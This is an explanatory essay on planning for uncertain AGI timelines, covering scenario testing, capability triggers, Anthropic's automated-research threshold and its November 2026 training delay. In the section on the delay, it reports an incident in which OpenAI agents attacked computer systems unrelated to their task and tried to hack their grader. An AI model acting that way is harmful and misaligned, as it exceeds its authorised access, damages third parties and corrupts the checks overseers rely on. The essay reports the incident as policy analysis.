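If a $250 million programme would prevent half of a $25 billion disaster, it is worthwhile when the disaster's probability is above 2%. If the disaster would cost $2.5 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.02%. Nobody can tell a 0.02% chance of an AI disaster from a 0.002% chance, so anyone can make the programme look worthwhile by describing a large enough disaster.

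One remedy is to compare precautions with one another. Many will look better than doing nothing, but a government can't afford them all. Some may even have a negative *r*, such as a rule that keeps defenders from using AI. It also helps to ask what happens if the danger never appears. A government can move its testers to other work, but a licensing system that protects established companies will have powerful supporters long after the reason for it has gone.

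Sarma and colleagues respond to the dispute by recommending measures that are useful in many scenarios. This approach works well for expertise and testing. It helps little in deciding whether a government should license AI developers or make them slow down, because both policies have large downsides if the danger turns out to be distant.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm from any source and recover from it, should be governments' main defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a superhuman AI or an amateur hacker.

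They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. If that works, everyone depends on a few companies and on the security of their models, so one failure can do a lot of damage. Resilience spreads protection across many organisations.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't claim that every resilience policy suits every view of AI. More technical expertise in government, better reporting by developers and research on risks would help even if the paper's view is mistaken. Releasing open models so that defenders can use them helps mainly if AI is a normal technology. Someone who expects a superhuman system to resist human control would see that release as a permanent mistake, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

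*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) supports resilience for a different reason. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will sometimes fail, yet companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention. Resilience is hard to fund because its benefits are spread across society, while a few organisations pay for it. But Mengesha thinks prevention still matters most for existential risks. Because a society cannot recover from a disaster that ends it, this is the main limit of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

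### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making turns Lempert, Popper and Bankes's search for robust plans into a procedure with roughly these steps.

1. Agree with the people affected on the available plans, the uncertainties and what would count as success.
2. Build a model that calculates how each plan performs in any given future.
3. Run every plan through hundreds or thousands of futures.
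4. Find out what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
5. Change the plan to fix that weakness, and test it again.
6. Work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

According to Mengesha, people who disagree about AGI dates can work together on every step but the last, whereas a plan built on one forecast tends to produce either gridlock or overconfidence.

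Suppose a government wants an agency that can test AI for a dangerous ability. The agency has to be ready when the ability first appears, and the treasury won't spend more than $350 million before then. The ability may appear in 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 years, and weaker systems may give six months', one year's or two years' warning. Combining these dates and warning times gives 15 scenarios. All the figures are invented.

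A full body costs $50 million a year and takes two years to build. The government could build it now or wait for the warning. It could also start with a small core team, which costs $10 million a year and takes a year to hire, and then spend another year expanding it after the warning.

| Plan | Futures in which it succeeds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Build the full body now | 6 of 15 | The ability appears within a year, or costs pass the limit because it takes 8 years or more |
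| Wait for the warning | 4 of 15 | The warning comes less than two years ahead, or the ability appears within a year |
| Hire a core team now and expand later | 8 of 15 | The warning comes six months ahead, or the ability appears within a year |
| Core team with standby contracts | 12 of 15 | The ability appears within a year |

The core team mostly fails because it takes a year to expand. The government could shorten this by signing standby contracts with outside testers and getting the legislature to approve the extra money in advance. If these steps cut the expansion to six months and cost another $5 million a year until the warning, the plan succeeds whenever the government has at least two years.

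No plan in the table is ready within a year. If the government needs help sooner, it could temporarily hire an existing group. METR's small team assessed Anthropic in about eleven weeks, so an outside group can at least produce something useful within a year.

The analyst chose which futures to include, so twelve successes in 15 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success. The choice can also hide a weakness in the plan. Every future here includes a warning, and without one the government would never expand its core team. Suppose the ability is eight years away and any warning would come a year ahead. Building the full body now would cost $400 million over those eight years, compared with $155 million for the core team with standby contracts. Suppose also that, if no warning came, having the full body in place would prevent $10 billion of harm. The government should then spend the extra $245 million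 to build it now if the chance of getting no warning is above about 2.5%.

The officials still have to make a fairly narrow judgement. They can ask whether past AI systems showed weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the full version, and that question is easier to study than the date of AGI.

### Setting triggers early enough

Adaptive pathways planning adds an order of actions and a rule for moving from one to the next. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat, 2013) sets out a well-known version developed for Dutch water management. A planner first works out the conditions in which each action will stop being good enough. A dike, for instance, might be high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise, however long that rise takes. The planner then maps which actions could follow, and prefers early steps that leave several later ones open. Finally,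 the planner chooses signposts (the measurements to watch) and triggers (the values that start the next action).

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the action. Suppose a small evaluation team is adequate until AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours, half the time. If expanding the team takes *L* months and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be no higher than

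160/2^(*L*/*d*) hours.

| Time needed to expand | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 1 year | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 2 years | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If progress follows the faster trend, a government that needed two years to expand had already missed its trigger by then, while one that needed six months still had time. Preparing to expand quickly can therefore be more useful than a better forecast.

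METR's estimate was also too imprecise for officials to be sure whether the horizon had passed even the 57-hour trigger. Testing only once a year makes this worse, because AI might cross the trigger just after a test, and on the faster trend the horizon grows eightfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues are right that annual assessments would be too slow if AGI might arrive in the late 2020s.

Their advice on triggers is less consistent. In their summary they ask for concrete triggers, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. In a later chapter they warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy has changed little.

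Both examples show how hard it is to write a good trigger. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler by March 2026, but whether that met the first condition depends on how reliable the AI has to be and how much human help it may have. The second condition is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure what share of AI research is automated, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. A usable trigger has to specify the test, the required success rate and who decides whether AI has passed.

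The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger automatically starts only cheap, reversible steps, such as calling a meeting or releasing standby money. Officials can then review the evidence before they impose costly rules. The lead time has to include this review, or the trigger will again come too late.

Mengesha points out that badly set triggers can cause false alarms, which damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, or missed alarms, which let harm build up. Without permanent staff and funding, regular monitoring decays into occasional check-ins. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what they would do in specified scenarios and what would make them act. An official could then see before a crisis that two agencies were each relying on the other. Companies already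 have internal safety thresholds, but the registry would also cover what everyone else does when a threshold is passed.

### What governments have done

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that civil servants can use to test their policies. The office made its first set of scenarios in 2023 by choosing five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. For the new edition, the office kept much of that structure, made job losses a separate uncertainty and rewrote every scenario.

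| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine work |
| Open Frontier | Much the same, but open models nearly match closed ones | Large layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | Can do most tasks of a remote worker | Many new roles, stable unemployment |
| Transformation Economy | Much the same, with less human involvement | Recession-level unemployment |
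| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unemployment above recession levels |

A department can use the scenarios to find the conditions in which a policy would fail. A scheme that retrains office workers for other computer-based jobs could do well in Augmented Growth but fail in Transformation Economy, where only half of the people AI replaces find new work and most of the new roles need physical presence, manual skill or human contact. The department could therefore add courses in care work or skilled trades now, and watch entry-level hiring for signs that it needs to expand them.

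The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios and leaves out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies. Without probabilities, ministers can easily choose the most convenient scenario, as Ord expects them to do with dates. The scenarios also leave out the earliest dates. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts from 2029 onwards, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks this could well happen before 2028. A department that takes that forecast seriously should add a scenario in which it has only a year.

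The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published a similar exercise. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judge all four plausible and assign no probabilities. Their paper doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

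Such scenarios go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their slow scenario, AI in 2030 handles well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. AI had reached roughly that level in software by early 2026. In Slow Burn, published in June, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, but three months after publication, AI apparently solved a major open problem in mathematics. A department that treats either scenario as the slowest plausible future may be planning for AI no more capable than what already exists.

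The United States has gone further by writing AGI planning into law. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. According to AGORA's online copy of the provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons", study what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part will be public.

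Senior leaders give the committee authority, but they have little time for it. Basumallik and colleagues note that the law provides no staff or budget and requires only quarterly meetings, so the committee might meet three or four times before it reports. By June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the committee existed, although the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, and they think such attention from Congress could keep the work moving.

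The law ends the committee on December 31, 2027. That could be just when the Pentagon needs it most if the AI Futures Project is right, but it is probably decades before AGI arrives if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right. A committee meant to plan across several time horizons should last until officials decide they no longer need it.

The separate framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models has a different gap. It requires assessments of systems with at least 500 users a year but excludes those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The assessments could therefore miss the systems that security officials most need to know about early.

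The White House has relied more on cooperation with companies. On September 29, 2026, it announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence", and the vice president praised the approach of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new Super Intelligence Force will carry out the accord with six leading developers. Under the plan, companies may be allowed to set up their own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Companies might write standards faster than Congress can pass a law, but the government would still need its own testers to check whether companies followed them.

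No government decision is publicly known to have changed because of the UK scenarios, the OECD scenarios or the Pentagon committee. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government used its earlier scenarios to test policies, and some may have changed plans without announcing it. Departments could show the effect by recording their preferred policy before each exercise, what they changed afterwards and which scenario led to the change.

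## Leaving dates out: safety thresholds based on what AI can do

Some people, such as Holly Elmore, think planners should pay far less attention to dates. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In 2025 she argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, so it was time to work on solutions. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

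### The case against following forecasts

Elmore had seen people drop projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turned out to be worse. They treated work as worthless unless they could finish it by the median date, although most projects do some good before they are finished. For example, a campaign that makes equal progress each year from 2025 to 2029 has done 60% of its work by the end of 2027.

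One reader agreed that people fixate on the median, but listed decisions that depend on dates. If the current US administration will make the most important choices about AI, campaigners need to win over different people than if a later one will. If those choices are many years away, officials may have forgotten what campaigners told them in 2025, and training new researchers becomes more useful than publicity.

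Benjamin Todd replied that expected dates had moved so much closer between 2022 and 2024 that many people should reconsider their plans. For example, building the effective altruism movement in general now looked less attractive to him than working directly on AI. But he agreed that nobody should adjust plans from month to month. He also thought many people should keep investing in skills and organisations that pay off in the 2030s, because this can multiply their influence about tenfold. Elmore accepted that career planning is one of the better reasons to look at forecasts, and objected mainly to people using them to choose policies.

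Other readers suspected that even a pause depends on dates. One cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who worries that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore answered that nobody can time a campaign that precisely, and that a disaster would win support for a pause mainly if people already knew the idea. Another reader quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who says that American presidents who get their way in Congress gain influence rather than use it up. This supports early campaigns that succeed, but is little evidence about those that fail.

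Elmore's plan depends partly on dates, since someone certain that AGI was 50 years away would have little reason to stop development now. In terms of the earlier research group example, she thinks the probability of early AGI is so far above her break-even point that no plausible forecast could bring it below. That is a good reason to ignore the next forecast revision, but only for people equally far from their own break-even points. The research group switches plans at 40%, and credible forecasts fall on both sides of that.

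### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A developer can leave out the date by promising to act when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets several such thresholds. One covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers.

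Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. The second case requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI was helping much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

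In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of AI progress requires tripling the rate of algorithmic progress if computing power keeps growing at its normal pace. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

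METR calls this an early warning threshold. The second case can happen well before the first, while people still do much of the research.

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to complete ambitious research on security against the best-equipped attackers. It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will also systematically test its models' behaviour, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish the results with outside review.

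None of this automatically stops training. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including protection against theft by well-resourced attackers, but says it can't commit to taking them if other companies don't. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced this approach, says it is better for a company to be honest about what it can't commit to than to make promises it won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

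### How Anthropic applied the threshold

Anthropic assesses itself against the threshold in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In the February 2026 report, it rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR agreed in May but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR asked for leading indicators, which would show acceleration earlier.

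Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

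The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

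In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra concluded from METR's separate estimate of Anthropic's acceleration by October that the company had crossed it by then.

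| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 15 | Cut-off date for the August risk report |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the report and says research is not yet twice as fast |
| October 26 | Its share prospectus warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review |
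| November 9 | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because progress that Anthropic expects can be enough to meet the threshold. Allowing this makes sense because by the time benchmark scores reveal faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. But it means that Anthropic based its decision partly on a forecast, and Zinner points out that outsiders can't check that forecast. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic kept it from publishing.

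The decision to act should also depend on the probability of a crossing and the loss from each possible mistake, not on whether the researchers "lean towards" a crossing. Suppose introducing the measures unnecessarily would mean a loss of 1, and not introducing them after a real crossing would mean a loss of 4. Anthropic should then act if the chance of a crossing is above 20%, the point at which the expected losses are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Researchers who lean towards "not crossed" may still put the chance at 40%, so a risk report would be more useful if it gave that probability.

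The threshold also requires Anthropic to judge why progress sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that AI assistance may not be the cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same gain later. If so, there would be little reason to expect even greater acceleration, and Anthropic would not have met its threshold. Watching OpenAI is one way to test this, since its researchers use AI agents too. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time.

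### Why the abilities are getting harder to measure

Neither case in Anthropic's threshold is a simple pass-or-fail test, and the available tests have few questions left that are difficult for models. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR described its time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", and gives no precise figures for models beyond that range.

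Five tasks are too few to distinguish a good model from an excellent one. If a model completes three of them, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% (95% confidence interval). Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate, because someone has to spend a month doing a month-long task to measure how long it takes. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess the human time for long tasks.

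On November 20, METR published its attempt to deal with this, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

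People have to judge whether a research idea is good, unlike a program, which a computer can test. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, welcomed these more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

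The results suggest that AI can't yet replace all of Anthropic's researchers, because researchers have to choose which questions to study and how to test the answers. The results provide less evidence about the second case, which doesn't require AI to make those choices. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much.

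### How early the warning has to come

A company's threshold, like a government's trigger, has to leave time for the response. Suppose a protection takes 12 months to build and AI's capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent trend in METR's time horizons. Capability will double three times, an eightfold increase, before the protection is ready, so the threshold can be no higher than one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the developer sets it at half the dangerous level, it gets four months' warning and then goes eight months without protection.

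The developer also has to notice that AI has crossed the threshold. METR's review appeared 113 days after the cut-off date it concerned, and on this trend AI's capabilities double about every four months, so the delay was almost one doubling. Anthropic's threshold differs from others because crossing it means progress has sped up. If progress is twice as fast, the doubling time falls to two months.

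| Time from crossing to working protection | Highest safe threshold if capability doubles every 4 months | Highest safe threshold if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% of the dangerous level | 25% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 16 months, including 4 to confirm the crossing | 6.3% | 0.4% |

At the faster rate, 12 months allows six doublings, or 64-fold growth. A model at the start of that period would have less than 2% of the final dangerous ability, which would be hard to recognise, so the best remedy is usually to shorten the lead time. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched its planned security research projects, seven months before it said it had met the threshold. The policy also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger weaker versions of the measures.

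A developer that isn't sure how fast AI will improve has to decide how much extra time to allow for building protections. Suppose the protections take a year to build, and the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that capability will double every four months and a 30% chance that it will double every two. A threshold at one-eighth of the dangerous level leaves enough time in the first case, but in the second, AI reaches the dangerous level after six months, when the protections are only half built. A threshold at one sixty-fourth leaves enough time in both cases, but if progress turns out to be slow, the developer starts a year earlier than it had to.

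If that year costs $50 million, the lower threshold is worth it when six months without protection would cause more than about $167 million in expected harm, because 30% of $167 million is $50 million. This ignores the savings if progress is fast, when the extra year would not be wasted. So the developer needs probabilities for how fast AI will improve over the next year or two, not a date for AGI, which would be harder to estimate and check.

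The protection also has to work once it is in place. Under another of its thresholds, Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in these filters that lasted until April 2026 and that the company had not noticed earlier. A lead time of 12 months should therefore include time to check that the measure covers everyone it is meant to cover.

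### Making sure a threshold leads to action

As Sarma and colleagues warned in their review for RAND, AI can pass a milestone without much changing in policy. Anthropic said in a share filing that it had met the threshold, but two days later Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

One answer is to require a review when AI crosses a threshold, even if nobody can agree beforehand on what it should decide. Anthropic has done part of this. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its redactions.

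But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It says that the company has met the threshold but its newest model has not, so it isn't clear that this minimum requirement applies yet, although Anthropic also plans outside review. The reviewers can criticise a decision but can't delay it. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and did so five times between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2.

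A stronger rule would set a deadline for a decision and say what happens if nobody makes one. For example, a law could require a company's board to publish the reasons for its decision within 30 days after a model crosses a threshold, and keep any new model inside the company until it does. The company could then no longer carry on as before by putting off the decision, and a false alarm would delay a new model's release by only a month.

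### Charities that plan for an ordinary future

Many charities ignore AGI dates without using a threshold instead. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, freedomandutility (2022) asked whether people working on problems such as climate change or global poverty took AGI forecasts into account. Most respondents thought these people did not.

One of them worked on bed-net distribution for the Against Malaria Foundation and said AGI dates made no difference to the job. The foundation follows new vaccines, insecticides and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through mosquito populations), because these could change how it fights malaria. The arrival of AGI would also affect its work, but until then the right thing was to protect as many people as possible.

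Another defended such charities as a hedge, because AGI may not arrive and somebody has to prepare for that case. A third reader imagined effective altruists in 1950 spending 40 years on the danger of nuclear war at the expense of research on everything else, and pointed out that nobody has a usable, quantitative prediction of how AGI would affect other causes.

The main difficulty is that AGI dates change the comparison between programmes that help people quickly and those that help slowly. Tristan Cook, who built the spending model with Corlouer, raised this problem and thought most people in other fields ignored it. The effect is large even if AGI comes as late as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect. The table uses their forecast to show how much better a slow programme has to be than one that helps people this year.

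| When the benefit arrives | Chance that AGI has not arrived | Required advantage if AGI makes the benefit worthless | Required advantage if AGI halves the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 80% | 1.25 times | 1.11 times |
| 2050 | 60% | 1.67 times | 1.25 times |
| 2065 | 40% | 2.5 times | 1.43 times |

The hedge argument is a reason for a donor to fund some work that matters only if life continues as normal, but not a reason for a charity to rank its own projects as if AGI were impossible. Suppose a programme whose benefits arrive in 2050 would do 1.3 times as much good as bed nets in an ordinary future. A charity that ignores AGI would choose the slow programme. But if AGI would make that programme worthless, and the probability of an ordinary future is 0.6, its expected value is 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 times that of the nets, which protect people from malaria this year whether or not AGI comes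 later.

Even bed nets have distant benefits, because a child saved in 2027 would live most of their life after 2050. AGI could make those years much better or cut them short. This matters to a donor choosing between saving children's lives and relieving pain today, but hardly at all to a charity choosing between two ways of preventing the same deaths. So a bed-net worker can reasonably ignore AGI forecasts, but a foundation choosing between nets and a 25-year development programme should take them into account.

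## Deciding to slow down: Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

Unlike a malaria charity, a company that trains the leading AI models might be able to change when AGI arrives. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Judging that decision requires an estimate of how much later dangerous AI will arrive because of it, which an ordinary timeline forecast doesn't provide.

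### From an employee statement to a delay

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement AI company employees signed in July, asked for tools to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet.

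He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling advanced AI. Researchers can learn much from today's models, so he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, AI companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and speed limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

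The delay came with Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

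As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

An ordinary forecast takes into account what people are likely to do. A conditional forecast gives the chance of AGI by a certain date if somebody takes a specified action. Anthropic needed two conditional forecasts, one with the delay and one without, because the difference between them is the delay's estimated effect. An ordinary forecast of, for example, a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 doesn't show whether a delay would halve that chance or leave it unchanged.

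The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, so it supplies only one side of the comparison.

Companies are more likely to delay training when their own progress alarms them, as in this invented example, so treating the delay as new information is an easy mistake.

| Speed of progress | Chance that the company delays | Chance of AGI by 2028 with a delay | Chance of AGI by 2028 without one |
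|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Slow | 20% | 15% | 20% |

If fast and slow progress are equally likely, an outsider who hears of a delay should conclude that progress is probably fast, and put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 51%. If the company doesn't delay, the same reasoning gives 30%. The delay seems to bring AGI closer, although it reduces the chance of AGI at either speed.

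Estimating the effect of the delay requires keeping the chances of fast and slow progress the same in both cases. The chance of AGI is then 37.5% with a delay and 45% without. A prediction market on "When will AGI arrive if Anthropic delays?" could easily produce the misleading 51%, because traders would treat the delay as evidence about Anthropic's progress.

### How six weeks became two or three days

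The day after Amodei's announcement, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. The group's related work suggests how continuing that research could shrink a six-week delay to a few days.

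*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) points out that a slowdown has to reduce something AI development needs, such as computing power or labour, or make companies use it less efficiently. Postponing one training run does little of either, because the researchers keep working and can probably use the idle chips for experiments or for further training of existing models.

The postponed run can also catch up, because a run that starts in January can use the better algorithms that researchers find in November and December. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes this problem in a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to cap how well pretrained models may predict text. Unused discoveries would accumulate under the cap, and a company could exploit them all at once when the cap ended.

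Not every advance needs a new pretraining run, either. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become a Superhuman AI Researcher through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to carry out tasks.

What remains is a period in which Anthropic's researchers work with an older model than they would otherwise have had. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction *g*, getting it 42 days late sets back later milestones by about

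42 × *g*/(1 + *g*) days.

| Research speed-up from the new model | Setback |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days |
| 8% | 3 days |
| 25% | 8 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

This is far simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows that a setback of two to three days implies that having the new model on time would have sped up research by only about 5% to 8% during those six weeks. Someone who expects the next model to be a much better researcher than the current one should expect a longer setback.

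The formula fails if the dangerous ability requires the postponed run itself, meaning that no amount of post-training could produce it in an older model. The delay could then approach the full six weeks, minus whatever time the better algorithms save.

The estimate also depends on what would have happened without the delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. If so, the delay achieved nothing. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

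If another company is about to reach the same ability, Anthropic's delay changes who gets there first but hardly changes the date. For this reason, Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that Amodei's September measures would address the risk. Downes cited Anthropic's own earlier view that a pause by one company would only change which company was ahead.

### Measures that would delay AI for longer

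The 14-day wait should achieve more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) independently ran the AI Futures Project's model for waits of 14 and 60 days in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research.

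| Measure | AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
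| Cap of 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion | |

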